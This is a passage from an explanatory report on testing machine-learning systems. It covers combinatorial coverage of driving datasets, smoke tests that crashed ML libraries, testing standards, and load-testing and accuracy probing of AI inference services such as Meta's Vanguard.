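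The tool works on tables, so for pictures or text a developer first has to extract columns such as image contrast or message length. Because it looks for mistakes on existing records, it would never report the empty cell for charities. A hand-written model of the business conditions does report it, which is a good reason to keep one even when the search is automatic.

### Missing road scenes at Bosch

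Bosch's research department worked mainly on combinations missing from the data. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues start with a domain model, a table of factors and values that road experts and computer vision experts fill in together. PICT uses the table to generate scene descriptions, which the team can simulate or give to drivers as filming instructions.

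Their internal case was a simulated child crossing the road in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. The model had ten factors, including the time of day, fog, the state of the road and whether the pedestrian was an adult or a child. The factors allow 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 if a wet or icy road always reflects light. PICT covered all 321 possible pairs of factor values with 21 tests.

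The team already had eight scenarios, which together covered 175 of the pairs (55%). PICT can build on existing tests, and it added 15 to cover the remaining pairs. The total was 23 tests, only two more than the 21 needed without keeping the old scenarios.

To imitate ordinary driving, in which nobody plans the combinations, the team also drew 100 random suites of each size. On average, suites of 21 scenes missed about 28 pairs and suites of 50 missed about three, while suites of 100 usually covered every pair. The array therefore needs about a fifth as many scenes as a random sample that usually covers every pair, a useful saving if each scene requires a trip with a camera car.

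A second model described the road, with 15 factors such as lane width, road shape and the type of lane markings. It has 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests cover every pair of values. The team then imagined discovering late that road friction matters. Starting again with friction as a sixteenth factor would still take only 420 tests. But all the existing tests had normal friction, and extending them to three other levels took 63 new ones. When the team instead gave the old tests random friction values, PICT added one test in one of ten trials and none in the others. It seems worth varying conditions at random, and recording the values, even before anyone has decided to test them.

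The team also measured two public collections of driving pictures, Cityscapes and the larger AEV data set. Neither had detailed information about the conditions in each picture, so the team used the object labels. Each label, such as "bus" or "tunnel", became a factor with two values, present and absent.

| Data set | Pictures | Labels | Possible pairs | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
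| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| AEV | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Four more pictures would supply the pairs missing from the Cityscapes training set, and five would do the same for the validation set. PICT lists what each picture should contain. A team can use such a list to decide where to send its cars next, but somebody has to read it critically. Of the roughly 229 pairs missing from the training set, 195 involve three labels that never vary. The labels for the visible part of the camera car and the edge of the picture are always present, and the label for licence plates is always absent. Pictures without the camera car in view aren't needed, so the team would do better to exclude those combinations or drop the labels.

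Other gaps are real. The validation set has no pictures of tunnels, so a developer who uses it to choose between models learns nothing about how they handle tunnels. In the AEV data, the labels with the most gaps were dirt from rain, speed bumps and the camera car.

The percentages measure only which objects appear together, not the weather or the light, so a data set could reach 100% without one picture taken at night. Gladisch and colleagues also did not measure whether any detector fails on the missing combinations. Their result is a list of pictures to collect, and the experiments with rotated digits give reason to doubt that such a list predicts errors.

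### Bugs in the learning software

Most developers train their models with a library, a collection of ready-made code, instead of writing the training procedure themselves. A bug in a library is an ordinary programming mistake, and correcting the faulty line benefits everyone who uses the library. A fault in a trained model lies in the numbers that training produced rather than in a line of code, and the usual remedies are different data or another round of training.

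In *Testing ML-based Systems*, Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021) argue that most problems in a neural network come from its learned parameters. They write that the network's code is generic and fairly simple, so it usually contains fewer mistakes than ordinary software, while the parameters are extremely complex and nearly impossible to test systematically. That is plausible for the network itself, but the libraries around it contain a lot of other code, where testers have found bugs using very simple methods.

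Herbold and Haar (2020), in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, tested the widely used libraries Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib. A smoke test only checks that the most important functions run at all. Here, a test failed if the library crashed while training or using a model, regardless of the model's quality.

They created 22 data sets to test algorithms that sort records into classes, and used 15 of them to test algorithms that group similar records without labels. Two were ordinary, and the rest were designed to be difficult to handle. One contained numbers up to 1.7 × 10^308, about the largest a computer normally stores. Others contained only zeros, records from only one class, or a different category in every row, as happens when someone leaves a customer number in the data by mistake.

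The algorithms also have settings, such as the smallest group of records that a decision tree may split off. Scikit-learn's neural-network classifier has 18 settings in the experiment, with 45 million combinations. Herbold and Haar changed one setting at a time from its default, which left 33 combinations. A pairwise array would have needed 1,101. They ran each data set with each of the 33, so their tests cover every data set with every value of each setting, but hardly any pairs of non-default values.

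They ran the tests in July 2020 on 72 algorithms and found eleven bugs that nobody had reported in that form:

| Library | Algorithm | Data that caused the crash | Settings that crashed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weka | Seven tree and rule learners | Largest numbers | All | Endless recursion used up the memory |
| Weka | Bayesian network | New category in every row | 5 of 7 | A counter overflowed and became negative |
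| Weka | Support vector machine | Largest numbers | Those that standardise the data | Standardising produced invalid numbers |
| Weka | EM clustering | Largest numbers | All | It asked another algorithm for −1 groups |
| Weka | Hierarchical clustering | Largest numbers | 1 of 15 | Some records ended up in no group |
| scikit-learn | Agglomerative clustering | Largest numbers | 1 of 19 | Repeated visits to the same points used up the memory |
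| scikit-learn | Two naive Bayes classifiers | A single class | 1 of 4 | A safeguard was missing |
| scikit-learn | Nearest centroid | All zeros | 1 of 2 | An adjustment made prediction impossible |
| scikit-learn | Birch clustering | Largest numbers | All | A calculation overflowed |
| scikit-learn | Ridge classifier | Largest numbers | All | A calculation overflowed |
| Spark MLlib | Gaussian mixture | Largest numbers | All | A calculation did not settle on a result |

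The data set with the largest numbers caused eight of the eleven crashes, and 18 of the 22 data sets caused none. Five of the crashes occurred whatever the settings. The other six needed a particular setting as well as awkward data, so tests with default settings alone could have missed them. These results fit the interaction rule, but the test design favours that finding because it would mostly have missed crashes that needed two unusual settings at once.

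Herbold and Haar consider two of the bugs severe, one in Weka's tree learners and one in scikit-learn's agglomerative clustering. Both use up all available memory and can crash other programs on the same machine. The libraries' developers often replied that the data triggering the bugs are rare, but usually agreed that the behaviour was a problem. Scikit-learn's developers soon fixed three of the bugs and linked another to a problem a user had reported more than three years earlier. Weka's developers acknowledged all five of theirs and invited fixes. Spark's developers decided not to fix the one reported to them.

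An attacker could deliberately send extreme values to a service that trains on its users' data, so the rarity of such data is a weaker defence than it seems. Several other algorithms stopped with a deliberate error message that their documentation does not mention. For example, three scikit-learn classifiers stop with an error when all training records belong to one class. A fraud detector that retrains every night with one of these classifiers would stop working after the first day without any fraud. Testing the whole application with the same data would show whether it catches the error.

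The tests took 93 hours in total, 79 of them on a data set with 10,000 categories per column that revealed no problems. Without that data set, a developer could run the suite every night. But the suite misses bugs that make a library train slightly worse models without crashing, and the developer will probably blame the data for the worse models.

### Data or settings?

An earlier experiment varied Weka's settings instead, using one ordinary data set for each of five algorithms. In *Applying Combinatorial Testing to Data Mining Algorithms* (2017), Chandrasekaran, Feng and colleagues built arrays that covered the settings from single values up to six-way combinations. They measured the share of the program's decision branches that the tests ran. The number of tests is in brackets.

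| Algorithm | Default settings | Pairwise | Three-way | Six-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apriori (finds association rules) | 29% | 67% (33) | 69% (132) | 69% (4,055) |
| EM (clustering) | 38% | 54% (11) | 54% (37) | 54% (463) |
| J48 (decision tree) | 37% | 55% (14) | 60% (48) | 60% (835) |
| K-means (clustering) | 22% | 70% (16) | 70% (49) | 70% (911) |
| Support vector machine | 35% | 44% (21) | 55% (76) | 55% (1,546) |

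Arrays were clearly better than the default settings, and three-way tests were almost as good as six-way tests. The team also planted artificial faults in three of the programs. Three-way tests detected 43% to 64% of them, depending on the program, and six-way tests detected less than half a percentage point more. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that data-mining software behaves much like other software under combinatorial testing.

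Coverage levelled off while the tests were still incomplete. Even the six-way arrays left 30% to 46% of the branches unused. Some of that code belongs to other algorithms and cannot run here, but some probably needs different data, which no array of settings can supply. For example, Herbold and Haar crashed J48, EM and other algorithms with data containing the largest numbers, whatever the settings. All 835 six-way tests of J48 could pass on ordinary data without revealing that bug. A tester who sees coverage level off should therefore look for a missing factor before raising *t*.

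The team tested invalid settings with only 9 to 18 tests per algorithm, each with one value that the program should reject. For J48, nine of these tests ran more branches than the 14 pairwise tests did, possibly because the program checks a value only when it needs it, after a lot of code has already run. Data size mattered little. With default settings, Apriori ran more of its branches on 14 weather records than on 8,124 mushroom records.

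### What standards and syllabuses ask for

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), a technical specification, applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose their tests based on the risks of the particular system. The specification's requirements incorporate the parts of the series on test processes and test documentation but not Part 4, which defines test design techniques, though according to the introduction testers can use those techniques on AI systems too. The specification also has its own sections on common test design techniques and coverage measures.

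In April 2026 the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which sets exams for professional testers, released a new syllabus for AI testing, *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026). Candidates are expected to apply metamorphic testing, check whether data are representative, and explain why testing a learned system often requires statistics. For language models, the syllabus covers exploratory testing, in which testers choose each test based on earlier results, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system. The board draws its exams from the syllabus's learning objectives, none of which mentions pairwise or combinatorial testing. Neither term is in the index, though the index does include neuron coverage, despite the evidence against it. Grossmann and colleagues, by contrast, list combinatorial testing among eleven methods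 for systems with learned parts.

The syllabus's omission is defensible for trained models, where arrays have shown only a modest advantage over random tests. It is harder to defend for the software that trains them, because six of the eleven bugs Herbold and Haar found depended on awkward data combined with a particular setting.

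## How is the capacity of an AI web service measured under load?

Combinatorial tests examine what a system outputs. When many people use the system at once, its owner also needs to know its capacity, which is how many requests it can handle before replies slow down or stop. A company that overestimates capacity buys too few chips and has failures at busy times, while one that underestimates it pays for idle chips. Engineers estimate capacity with load tests, and have to check separately whether the answers stay correct under load.

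### The path of a request

When a customer writes to the shop's support assistant, the message reaches a gateway, a program that accepts connections from outside. A router then chooses one of several identical copies of the model (replicas). On that replica, a model server passes the message to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on a graphics chip (GPU). The engine groups messages into batches so the chip can process several at once. The reply travels back the same way.

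A language model processes the message in two phases. Prefill processes the whole input and produces the first token, which is a word or part of a word. Decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits a request's total time into waiting, prefill and decode.

*Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes how requests can wait in several places at Meta and elsewhere. A gateway accepts work whenever it can take a connection, even if nothing behind it has room. A model server that makes callers wait when it is full holds a queue in its own memory. vLLM, a widely used engine, keeps another queue behind the batch it is running. The router can also send a request to a busy replica while another has space.

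Little's law gives the size of these queues. The number of requests inside a service equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. At 5,000 requests per second, an average stay of 13 seconds means 65,000 requests in progress. If requests may wait up to five minutes, there can be 1.5 million requests at once. Each one keeps a connection open and loses its place if that connection drops.

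### Latency, throughput and service-level objectives

Latency is the time between sending a request and getting the reply. Engineers usually report it as a percentile, because an average can hide slow replies. Suppose 980 of 1,000 requests take 40 milliseconds and the other 20 take three seconds. The average is 99 milliseconds, which matches none of the requests. The 90th-percentile latency, the time within which 90% of requests finish, is 40 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile latency is three seconds.

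Throughput is the number of requests, or tokens, that the service completes per second. Capacity is the highest request rate at which the service still meets its service-level objectives, such as answering 90% of requests within 50 milliseconds. A looser objective therefore gives the same machines a higher capacity.

Language models need more than one latency measure because the customer sees the reply appear gradually. Time to first token covers waiting and prefill, and time per output token is the average time for each later token. If the first token takes half a second and the next 199 take 20 milliseconds each, the whole reply takes about 4.5 seconds. If the reply then freezes for two seconds halfway through, the time per output token rises only from 20 to 30 milliseconds, which looks harmless, so Agrawal and colleagues recommend also looking at the individual gaps between tokens. They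 put typical reading speed at about six tokens per second, or one every 167 milliseconds.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial service and found that time to first token grows mainly with the length of the input, while total time grows with the length of the output. Latency objectives should therefore differ by use. At the 95th percentile, *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) allows two seconds to the first token and ten seconds in total for a short chat, but 15 and 60 seconds for an input of 32,000 tokens. To pass, a service must also have an error rate of at most 1% and no steady rise in delay, which would mean that a queue is growing and the service will miss its limits later.

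Published production figures are often less strict. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that three of Alibaba's applications kept the hourly mean time to first token below two seconds and the hourly mean time per token below 20 milliseconds for a week. Hourly means give little information about the slowest 1% of requests.

### Ramps, spikes and long runs

A ramp test raises the request rate in steps until the service misses an objective. The size of the steps limits the precision of the result. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) measured a median time to first token of 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users on one chip and 12,068 milliseconds with 500. It tested no loads in between, so the limit could be almost anywhere from 200 to 500 users.

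A tester can find the limit more precisely by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between the highest rate that passed and the lowest that failed. Five such tests would narrow the 300-user range to about nine users. *Solyx AI Grid* (2026) uses bisection to find the highest rate at which 95% of requests succeed and the 95th-percentile time to first token stays within its target.

Spike tests add bursts of requests. One workload in *Solyx AI Grid* sends ten requests per second, plus 50 at once every 30 seconds. The bursts raise the average rate only to about 11.7 requests per second, but each one adds 50 requests to the queue.

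Random arrivals are more realistic than evenly spaced ones, and a tester can change how much they cluster without changing the average rate. Alibaba Cloud's *Service stress testing* (2026), the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes a burstiness setting for this, where 1 gives ordinary random arrivals and lower values give more clustering. Pham and Gedikli (2026), in *Scalable AI Inference*, used three traffic patterns, all averaging one request every two seconds, to test a service that judges the sentiment of texts. The pattern they call moderately bursty has more regular arrivals than the one they call "steady", so a label alone can mislead. They also shut down parts of the system while the traffic was running, which makes it a stress test as well.

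A constant-rate test holds one rate for a long time. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (Abdelfattah, Tirumalai and colleagues, 2026) describes Vanguard, a load-testing system built at Meta, which runs such tests for one to four hours to check stability. Long runs can expose slow problems such as a gradual loss of memory, but they execute little code that shorter runs miss. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) compares replays of the same kind of traffic for 20 minutes and for an hour. The longer run executed 33 statements of vLLM's code that the shorter run did not, and missed 32 that the shorter run executed.

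### Clients that wait and clients that don't

The program that sends the test requests, called the client or load generator, can badly distort the result. Suppose a request is due every 10 milliseconds for 100 seconds, 10,000 in all. The server normally answers in one millisecond but freezes once for 10 seconds.

A closed-loop client waits for the reply to each request before sending the next. During the freeze it waits for a single reply, so it records one request that took 10 seconds and about 9,000 that took one millisecond, which gives a 99th-percentile latency of one millisecond.

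An open-loop client sends each request when it is due, whether or not earlier replies have arrived. During the freeze, 1,000 requests are due. If the server clears the backlog at once when it recovers, their waits fall in steps of 0.01 seconds, from 10 seconds for the earliest request to 0.01 seconds for the last. The slowest 100 of the 10,000 requests, or 1%, all waited more than nine seconds, so the 99th-percentile latency is about nine seconds.

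Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006) warned in *Open Versus Closed* that system designers generally paid little attention to the difference between the two kinds of client. The engineer Gil Tene later popularised the name "coordinated omission" for the missing slow requests. Brooker (2023) gives an example in which a closed-loop test understates the 99th percentile at least 25-fold, and points out that the simplest loop a programmer can write has this flaw. Tene built a load generator, *wrk2*, to avoid it, and admits in its documentation that he was once unaware of the problem himself.

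Papers still disagree on how to generate load when testing chat services. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) requires open-loop requests, which are sent on schedule whether or not earlier ones have been answered, because otherwise an overloaded service receives less load and looks healthy. *LLMRunner* (2026) argues for simulated users who wait for each reply, pause to read it and then write again, as people do. In real traffic, each customer of the support assistant waits for a reply before writing again, but new customers keep arriving however slow the assistant is. A realistic test would therefore start new conversations on schedule and make each simulated customer wait within a conversation.

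An open-loop client helps only if it can keep to its schedule. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, tested load generators at Google against a simulated server that replied without delay, so any delay they measured came from the generator. At a target of 1,000 requests per second, vLLM's testing tool reached 146 and Inference X reached 443. Such tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of false delay.

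Both tools run as a single process, which has to record every arriving token by itself. Chandrasekar and Kramberger model it as a queue in which the average wait is

*W* = *λ* · E[*S*²] / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where *λ* is the number of tokens arriving per second, E[*S*²] is the average of the squared time needed to record one, and *ρ* is the share of time the process is busy. Going from 50% busy to 99% busy makes the wait 99 times as long. Spreading the work over several processes keeps *ρ* low, and their own tool, Inference Perf, reached the full 1,000 requests per second with 0.63 milliseconds of added delay. A tester should therefore compare the rate that the client actually sent with the rate requested before blaming the server for slow replies.

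### Warm-up, batching and neighbours

A short, simple load test of an AI service can be unreliable because the service often starts slowly while its software loads the model, compiles parts of it for the chip and fills its caches. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that throughput in the first two to five minutes differs substantially from later throughput. *When Does Decomposition Help?* extended its warm-up from 60 to 120 seconds, and excluded that period from its results, because a pilot run still had a backlog from start-up after two minutes.

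For language models, performance in the first minutes of a test can also look better than it will be later. The engine stores intermediate results for every conversation in the chip's memory, and when this memory fills up, it interrupts some requests to make room for others. *Think Before You Grid-Search* calls results from before that point "honeymoon numbers". Warm-up therefore lasts until the measurements stop changing, and a fixed number of seconds may be too short.

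Batching makes latency depend on how many other people are using the service. In dynamic batching, the engine processes requests that arrive close together as one group. Suppose a batch takes 10 milliseconds plus one millisecond per request, and can hold up to 32 requests. A request that arrives while a batch is running joins the next one. With evenly spaced arrivals, the service settles at these values:

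| Requests per second | Requests in each batch | Time per batch | 90% of requests finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 20 ms | 38 ms |
| 600 | 15 | 25 ms | 48 ms |
| 700 | 23 | 33 ms | 63 ms |
| 750 | 30 | 40 ms | 76 ms |
| 800 | 32 (full) | 42 ms | 3 seconds after one minute, and rising |

As traffic rises, larger batches let the service handle more requests with only moderately longer waits, until the batches are full at about 762 requests per second. Above that rate, the queue grows for as long as the traffic lasts. If the objective is to answer 90% of requests within 50 milliseconds, the capacity is about 620 requests per second. A straight line drawn through latencies measured at 500 and 600 requests per second would not predict the sharp rise in latency at higher rates.

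Once load exceeds capacity, the outcome depends on how the service handles excess requests. Novotny and colleagues replayed requests at about twice the capacity of one chip. Without a limit on the queue, the chip stayed busy and produced tokens at the same rate as before, but its goodput, the rate of requests completed in time, fell to zero because it was processing requests whose senders had already given up. In this test, the collapse was visible only in goodput. With the queue limited to about one batch per replica, the server refused the excess requests immediately and kept completing the rest.

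The limits also affect one another. In a separate test at Meta, increasing the batch size from 256 to 320 raised throughput by 10% to 15%, but with a limit of 300 waiting requests, 15.4% of attempts timed out. Reducing that limit to 100 cut the timeout rate to 1.6%.

The result also depends on the hardware, what else is running on it, and the model's settings. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that estimates differed systematically by 4.9% between two generations of NVIDIA chip, the A100 and the H100. Other models on the same machine reduced throughput by 10% to 25% because they competed for memory and cache, yet load tests normally use machines running nothing else. Chandrasekar and Kramberger got 6,767 tokens per second when the model always picked the most likely next token, and 5,573 on the same hardware when it picked partly at random, as production chatbots commonly do.

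### Meta's Vanguard

Vanguard automates load tests for models that Meta is about to launch or has already launched. The models wait in a queue, with the most important first. A worker program takes one, looks up its files, settings and objectives in a registry, requests machines from an allocator and starts the model. A replayer sends it open-loop traffic at the rate a strategy engine chooses. A collector gathers latency percentiles, throughput, errors and GPU use, a health assessor compares them with the objectives, and a logger saves everything for later analysis.

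The strategy engine can use one of five methods. It can step through a fixed list of rates, use a binary search, follow the algorithm that adjusts capacity in production, hold a constant rate, or run an adaptive search that reacts to the health of the service after every run. The health assessor sorts the service into one of five states:

| State | Meaning | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Every measurement is at least 20% inside its limit | Below 0.6 |
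| Warn | Every measurement is inside its limit, but with less than 20% to spare | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Unhealthy | At least one measurement breaks its limit from time to time | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Critical | A main measurement keeps breaking its limit | 0.95 to 1.0 |
| Overloaded | The service cannot process requests at the rate it receives them | Above 1.0 |

The score is a weighted sum of the measurements, each scaled relative to its limit. This sum may not match the descriptions. For example, if latency carries half the weight and is at its limit, while everything else is at 20% of its limit, the score is only 0.6, which is barely a warning. The paper does not give the weights, so it is unclear how often this happens.

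Vanguard accepts a worse state only after it has lasted two measurement periods, and a better one only after three, so that a brief spike does not change the verdict. Abdelfattah and colleagues report that the weighted score and these delays together reduced false alarms by about 40%.

The adaptive search starts at the lowest rate in its range, with a step equal to a quarter of the range. Suppose the range is 1,000 to 9,000 requests per second and the service really can handle 6,200:

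| Run | Requests per second | State | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Healthy | Add 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | Healthy | Add 2,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | Warn | Halve the step and add 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | Warn | Halve the step and add 500 |
| 5 | 6,500 | Critical | Go back 500 and halve the step |
| 6 | 6,000 | Warn | Stop and report 6,000 |

The search stops when its best passing rate has barely changed over three runs. If run 5 had failed only because of one or two brief spikes, the search would have gone up by half a step instead of going back.

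The published procedure can underestimate capacity when a service fails suddenly. Suppose the service stays healthy up to a rate of 6,200 and then collapses. The search tries 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000, returns to 5,000 and stops, because 5,000 has now been the best rate three times. It never uses the smaller step it had just calculated, and its estimate is 19% too low. The errors measured at Meta are much smaller, so either its models usually show some decline before they fail or the working system differs from the published procedure.

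Abdelfattah and colleagues evaluated Vanguard on 14 models:

| Type | Models | Parameters | Requests per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 4 | 100 to 500 million | 3,200 to 10,700 | A100 |
| Ranking | 4 | 80 million to 1 billion | 411 to 8,600 | A100 |
| Vision | 3 (two for images, one for video) | 150 to 600 million | 320 to 2,400 | One A100, two H100 |
| Language | 3 | 350 million to 1.5 billion | 420 to 1,800 | One A100, two H100 |

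They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how far the capacity estimates were from the capacity seen in production:

| Feature switched off | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Objectives that combine several measurements | 9.1% |
| Monitoring of GPU health | 12.8% |
| Allowance for batching | 14.3% |
| Open-loop requests | 18.7% |
| Exclusion of warm-up | 27.4% |
| Replay of recorded traffic | 31.6% |

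Replaying recorded traffic mattered most for accuracy. With synthetic requests, the error for recommendation models reached about 30%, because the requests had different features from real ones. Recorded requests reduced it to between 2% and 6%. Abdelfattah and colleagues conclude that a simple sweep through fixed rates with realistic requests beats an adaptive search with synthetic ones. In their experiments, the adaptive search with synthetic requests did worse than Meta's older tool, which had an error of 18.1%. They give no figure for a sweep with recorded traffic, so that half of the comparison rests on the team's experience.

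Across 52 launches, Vanguard's estimates were on average 2.1% below the throughput that Meta later observed, and 95% of them were between 14.8% too low and 10.6% too high. The observed figure is the 90th percentile of throughput during a week of use, which equals capacity only if traffic pushes the machines to their limit. The team says this happened regularly. But if engineers use Vanguard's estimate to choose the number of machines, the traffic per machine will tend to end up near that estimate, which may explain some of the agreement.

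Abdelfattah and colleagues report that tuning guided by load tests reduced the number of GPUs for individual models by 49% to 83%, while their conclusion puts the reduction in excess capacity at 15% to 83%. Before Vanguard, a significant share of launches had too little capacity and caused repeated incidents. The researchers write that these incidents fell substantially, but they give no counts.

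Vanguard leaves the evaluation of generative models such as chatbots to future work because their replies differ in length and their conversations take up varying amounts of the chip's memory. In preliminary experiments, results for these models varied more from run to run.

### Language models under realistic traffic

Realistic requests also matter when testing language models. *ServeGen* (2025) used 30,000 real requests that Alibaba received over ten minutes to compare ways of estimating how many copies of a model a service needs. A common kind of synthetic traffic, which matches only the overall rate and lengths of requests, led to an estimate of 12 copies. Traffic that imitated each client separately led to an estimate of 25. Running the real requests took 24 copies, so the common method would have provided only half the capacity needed.

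Gretz and colleagues, from IBM Research and Red Hat, studied agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and use tools between calls. They first tuned four large models with public recordings of other services' traffic. They then ran agents on benchmark tasks, recorded every call in full and replayed the recordings at increasing load. With the agent recordings, the best number of simultaneous sessions was about half the number found with the public recordings, and throughput per GPU was about 60% of the earlier figure, so a company that had bought machines based on the public data would have had far too few.

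Replaying is more repeatable than running the agents again, because an agent may solve the same task in 20 steps one day and 100 the next. For each session, Gretz and colleagues divided the number of input tokens by the number in the original recording. The 95th percentile of this ratio was at most 1.18 for replays and up to 4.98 for new runs. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports a similar check of the whole service, in which a two-hour replay came within 2.9% of the original total queuing time.

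The replays also exposed a fault in the router. It gives priority to replicas that have already processed a session's opening text, because they can reuse the stored results. All the recorded sessions from one benchmark began with the same long description of the available tools, so the router sent most of them to the first few replicas and left the others almost idle. The sessions in the public recordings share no opening text, so they could not have triggered the fault. The team fixed it by giving the router an exact count of the tokens to be processed instead of an estimate.

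These recordings came from agents working on benchmark tasks, so Gretz and colleagues compared them with about 2.2 million requests from a live service over four days. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For input length, the distance was 0.135 to 0.161 for four of their benchmarks and 0.223 for the public data, so their recordings were closer to real use, but none matched it. The comparison covered only the lengths of individual requests, not the order or timing of requests within a session.

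Novotny and colleagues ran two complete systems on the same live traffic at Meta, for a service that used a language model to classify posts and live video. The older system sent requests at a fixed rate that engineers set by hand, and had no limit on the queue at each replica. Engineers had chosen 68 GPUs for it based on load tests, but it began to produce errors at about two-thirds of the rate per GPU that those tests had predicted. The newer system refused excess requests at each replica and adjusted its sending rate every 15 seconds, and it needed only 39 GPUs. It could save GPUs by letting work queue for hours because, unlike with a chatbot, no user was waiting for the results. On the two busiest days, the lowest-priority requests waited a median of 6.6 hours in the newer system, against half an hour in the older one.

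Even an accurate capacity estimate becomes outdated. In the year of traffic that Nixon and colleagues analysed, inputs grew longer and outputs shorter, and days with similar numbers of requests could involve quite different amounts of work. Load tests therefore need to be repeated with fresh recordings of traffic. At Meta, automatic repeat tests found slowdowns within hours of a software change or a model being retrained.

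Recorded traffic, like any collected data set, also misses rare combinations of conditions. Gretz and colleagues ran 24 tests and logged which parts of vLLM's code each one used. None reached the code that moves stored conversation data from main memory back to the GPU. It runs only when the conversations need more memory than the GPU has and a user returns after a gap long enough for the engine to have moved the data out. The team then generated synthetic traffic that met both conditions, and it ran 124 code statements that no earlier test had reached.

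## How can a test tell whether a service still answers correctly?

Load tests count the replies that arrive in time, so a fast wrong answer counts as a success. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an extreme example. An engineer ran Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's downloadable language model, on the vLLM engine and sent it 4,000 test requests. The service completed 3,997, which would satisfy almost any limit on errors. But the replies contained only 218 valid tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as look up an order. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 in the same test.

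### Questions with known answers inside the load

To notice such a failure, a tester has to both time and check the answers during the load test. For the shop's support assistant, the tester can replay recorded traffic and mix in probes, which are messages with known right answers. For example, the tester creates an order in the shop's database that is due on Friday, then asks when it will arrive. A probe can also be a pair of messages linked by a metamorphic relation, such as the same complaint with and without typing errors.

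The tester sends the probes under several conditions and compares the share of right answers. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Traffic | Order tool working | Order tool times out on one call in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (20% of capacity) | 90% | 88% |
| Busy (90% of capacity) | 87% | 76% |

Heavy traffic alone lowers the score by three points, and the faulty tool alone lowers it by two. If the losses added up, the service would score 85% under both, but it scores 76%. Perhaps the assistant retries every failed lookup, and on a busy service the retries lengthen the queue until more lookups time out. Separate load and fault tests would miss this extra loss.

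The probes must take the same route as other messages, without priority. Some services reuse stored replies for similar questions, so each probe needs its own order number. Otherwise the test measures the stored replies instead of the model. The tester should also alternate quiet and busy periods, since a software update halfway through the test could otherwise look like an effect of traffic.

A test should count missing replies separately. Long, difficult questions tend to time out first, so accuracy among the replies that arrive can rise when a service is overloaded.

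### How many probes are enough?

Suppose that when a service is busy, it sends one request in ten to a smaller backup model that is right 60% of the time, while the main model is right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. With 100 probes sent when the service is busy and 100 when it is quiet, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3-point loss. The busy service would score at least as well as the quiet one more than a quarter of the time.

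The number of probes needed under each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For 90% and 87%, this is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 probes per condition. If probes make up 1% of a load of 100 requests per second, collecting them takes half an hour, so they fit easily into a constant-rate test of one to four hours like those at Meta. Detecting a fall half as large takes almost four times as many.

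A test needs fewer questions if it asks the same ones under both conditions, because the tester no longer has to allow for one set being harder than the other. Suppose that under load 5% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, again a net loss of three points. About 610 questions, each sent once under each condition, are enough to detect this loss. The questions still have to differ from one another, like the messages for each row of a covering array.

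A faulty replica can also cause the fall to 87%. If one of ten replicas is right 60% of the time and the others 90%, the overall score is the same as with the backup model. The tester should therefore record which replica and which model answered each probe, and compare their scores separately.

### Why traffic can change an answer

Even a service with no backup model and no faults can give different answers when it is busy, because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits. Suppose it keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition.

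Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how traffic changes the order:

1. Dynamic batching makes the size of each batch depend on the traffic.
2. In a large batch, each core of the chip can add up the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the program may split one request's sum among several cores and then add the subtotals.
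3. The new order rounds differently, which slightly changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change can put the other one first. The model builds the rest of its reply on that token, so the two replies diverge.

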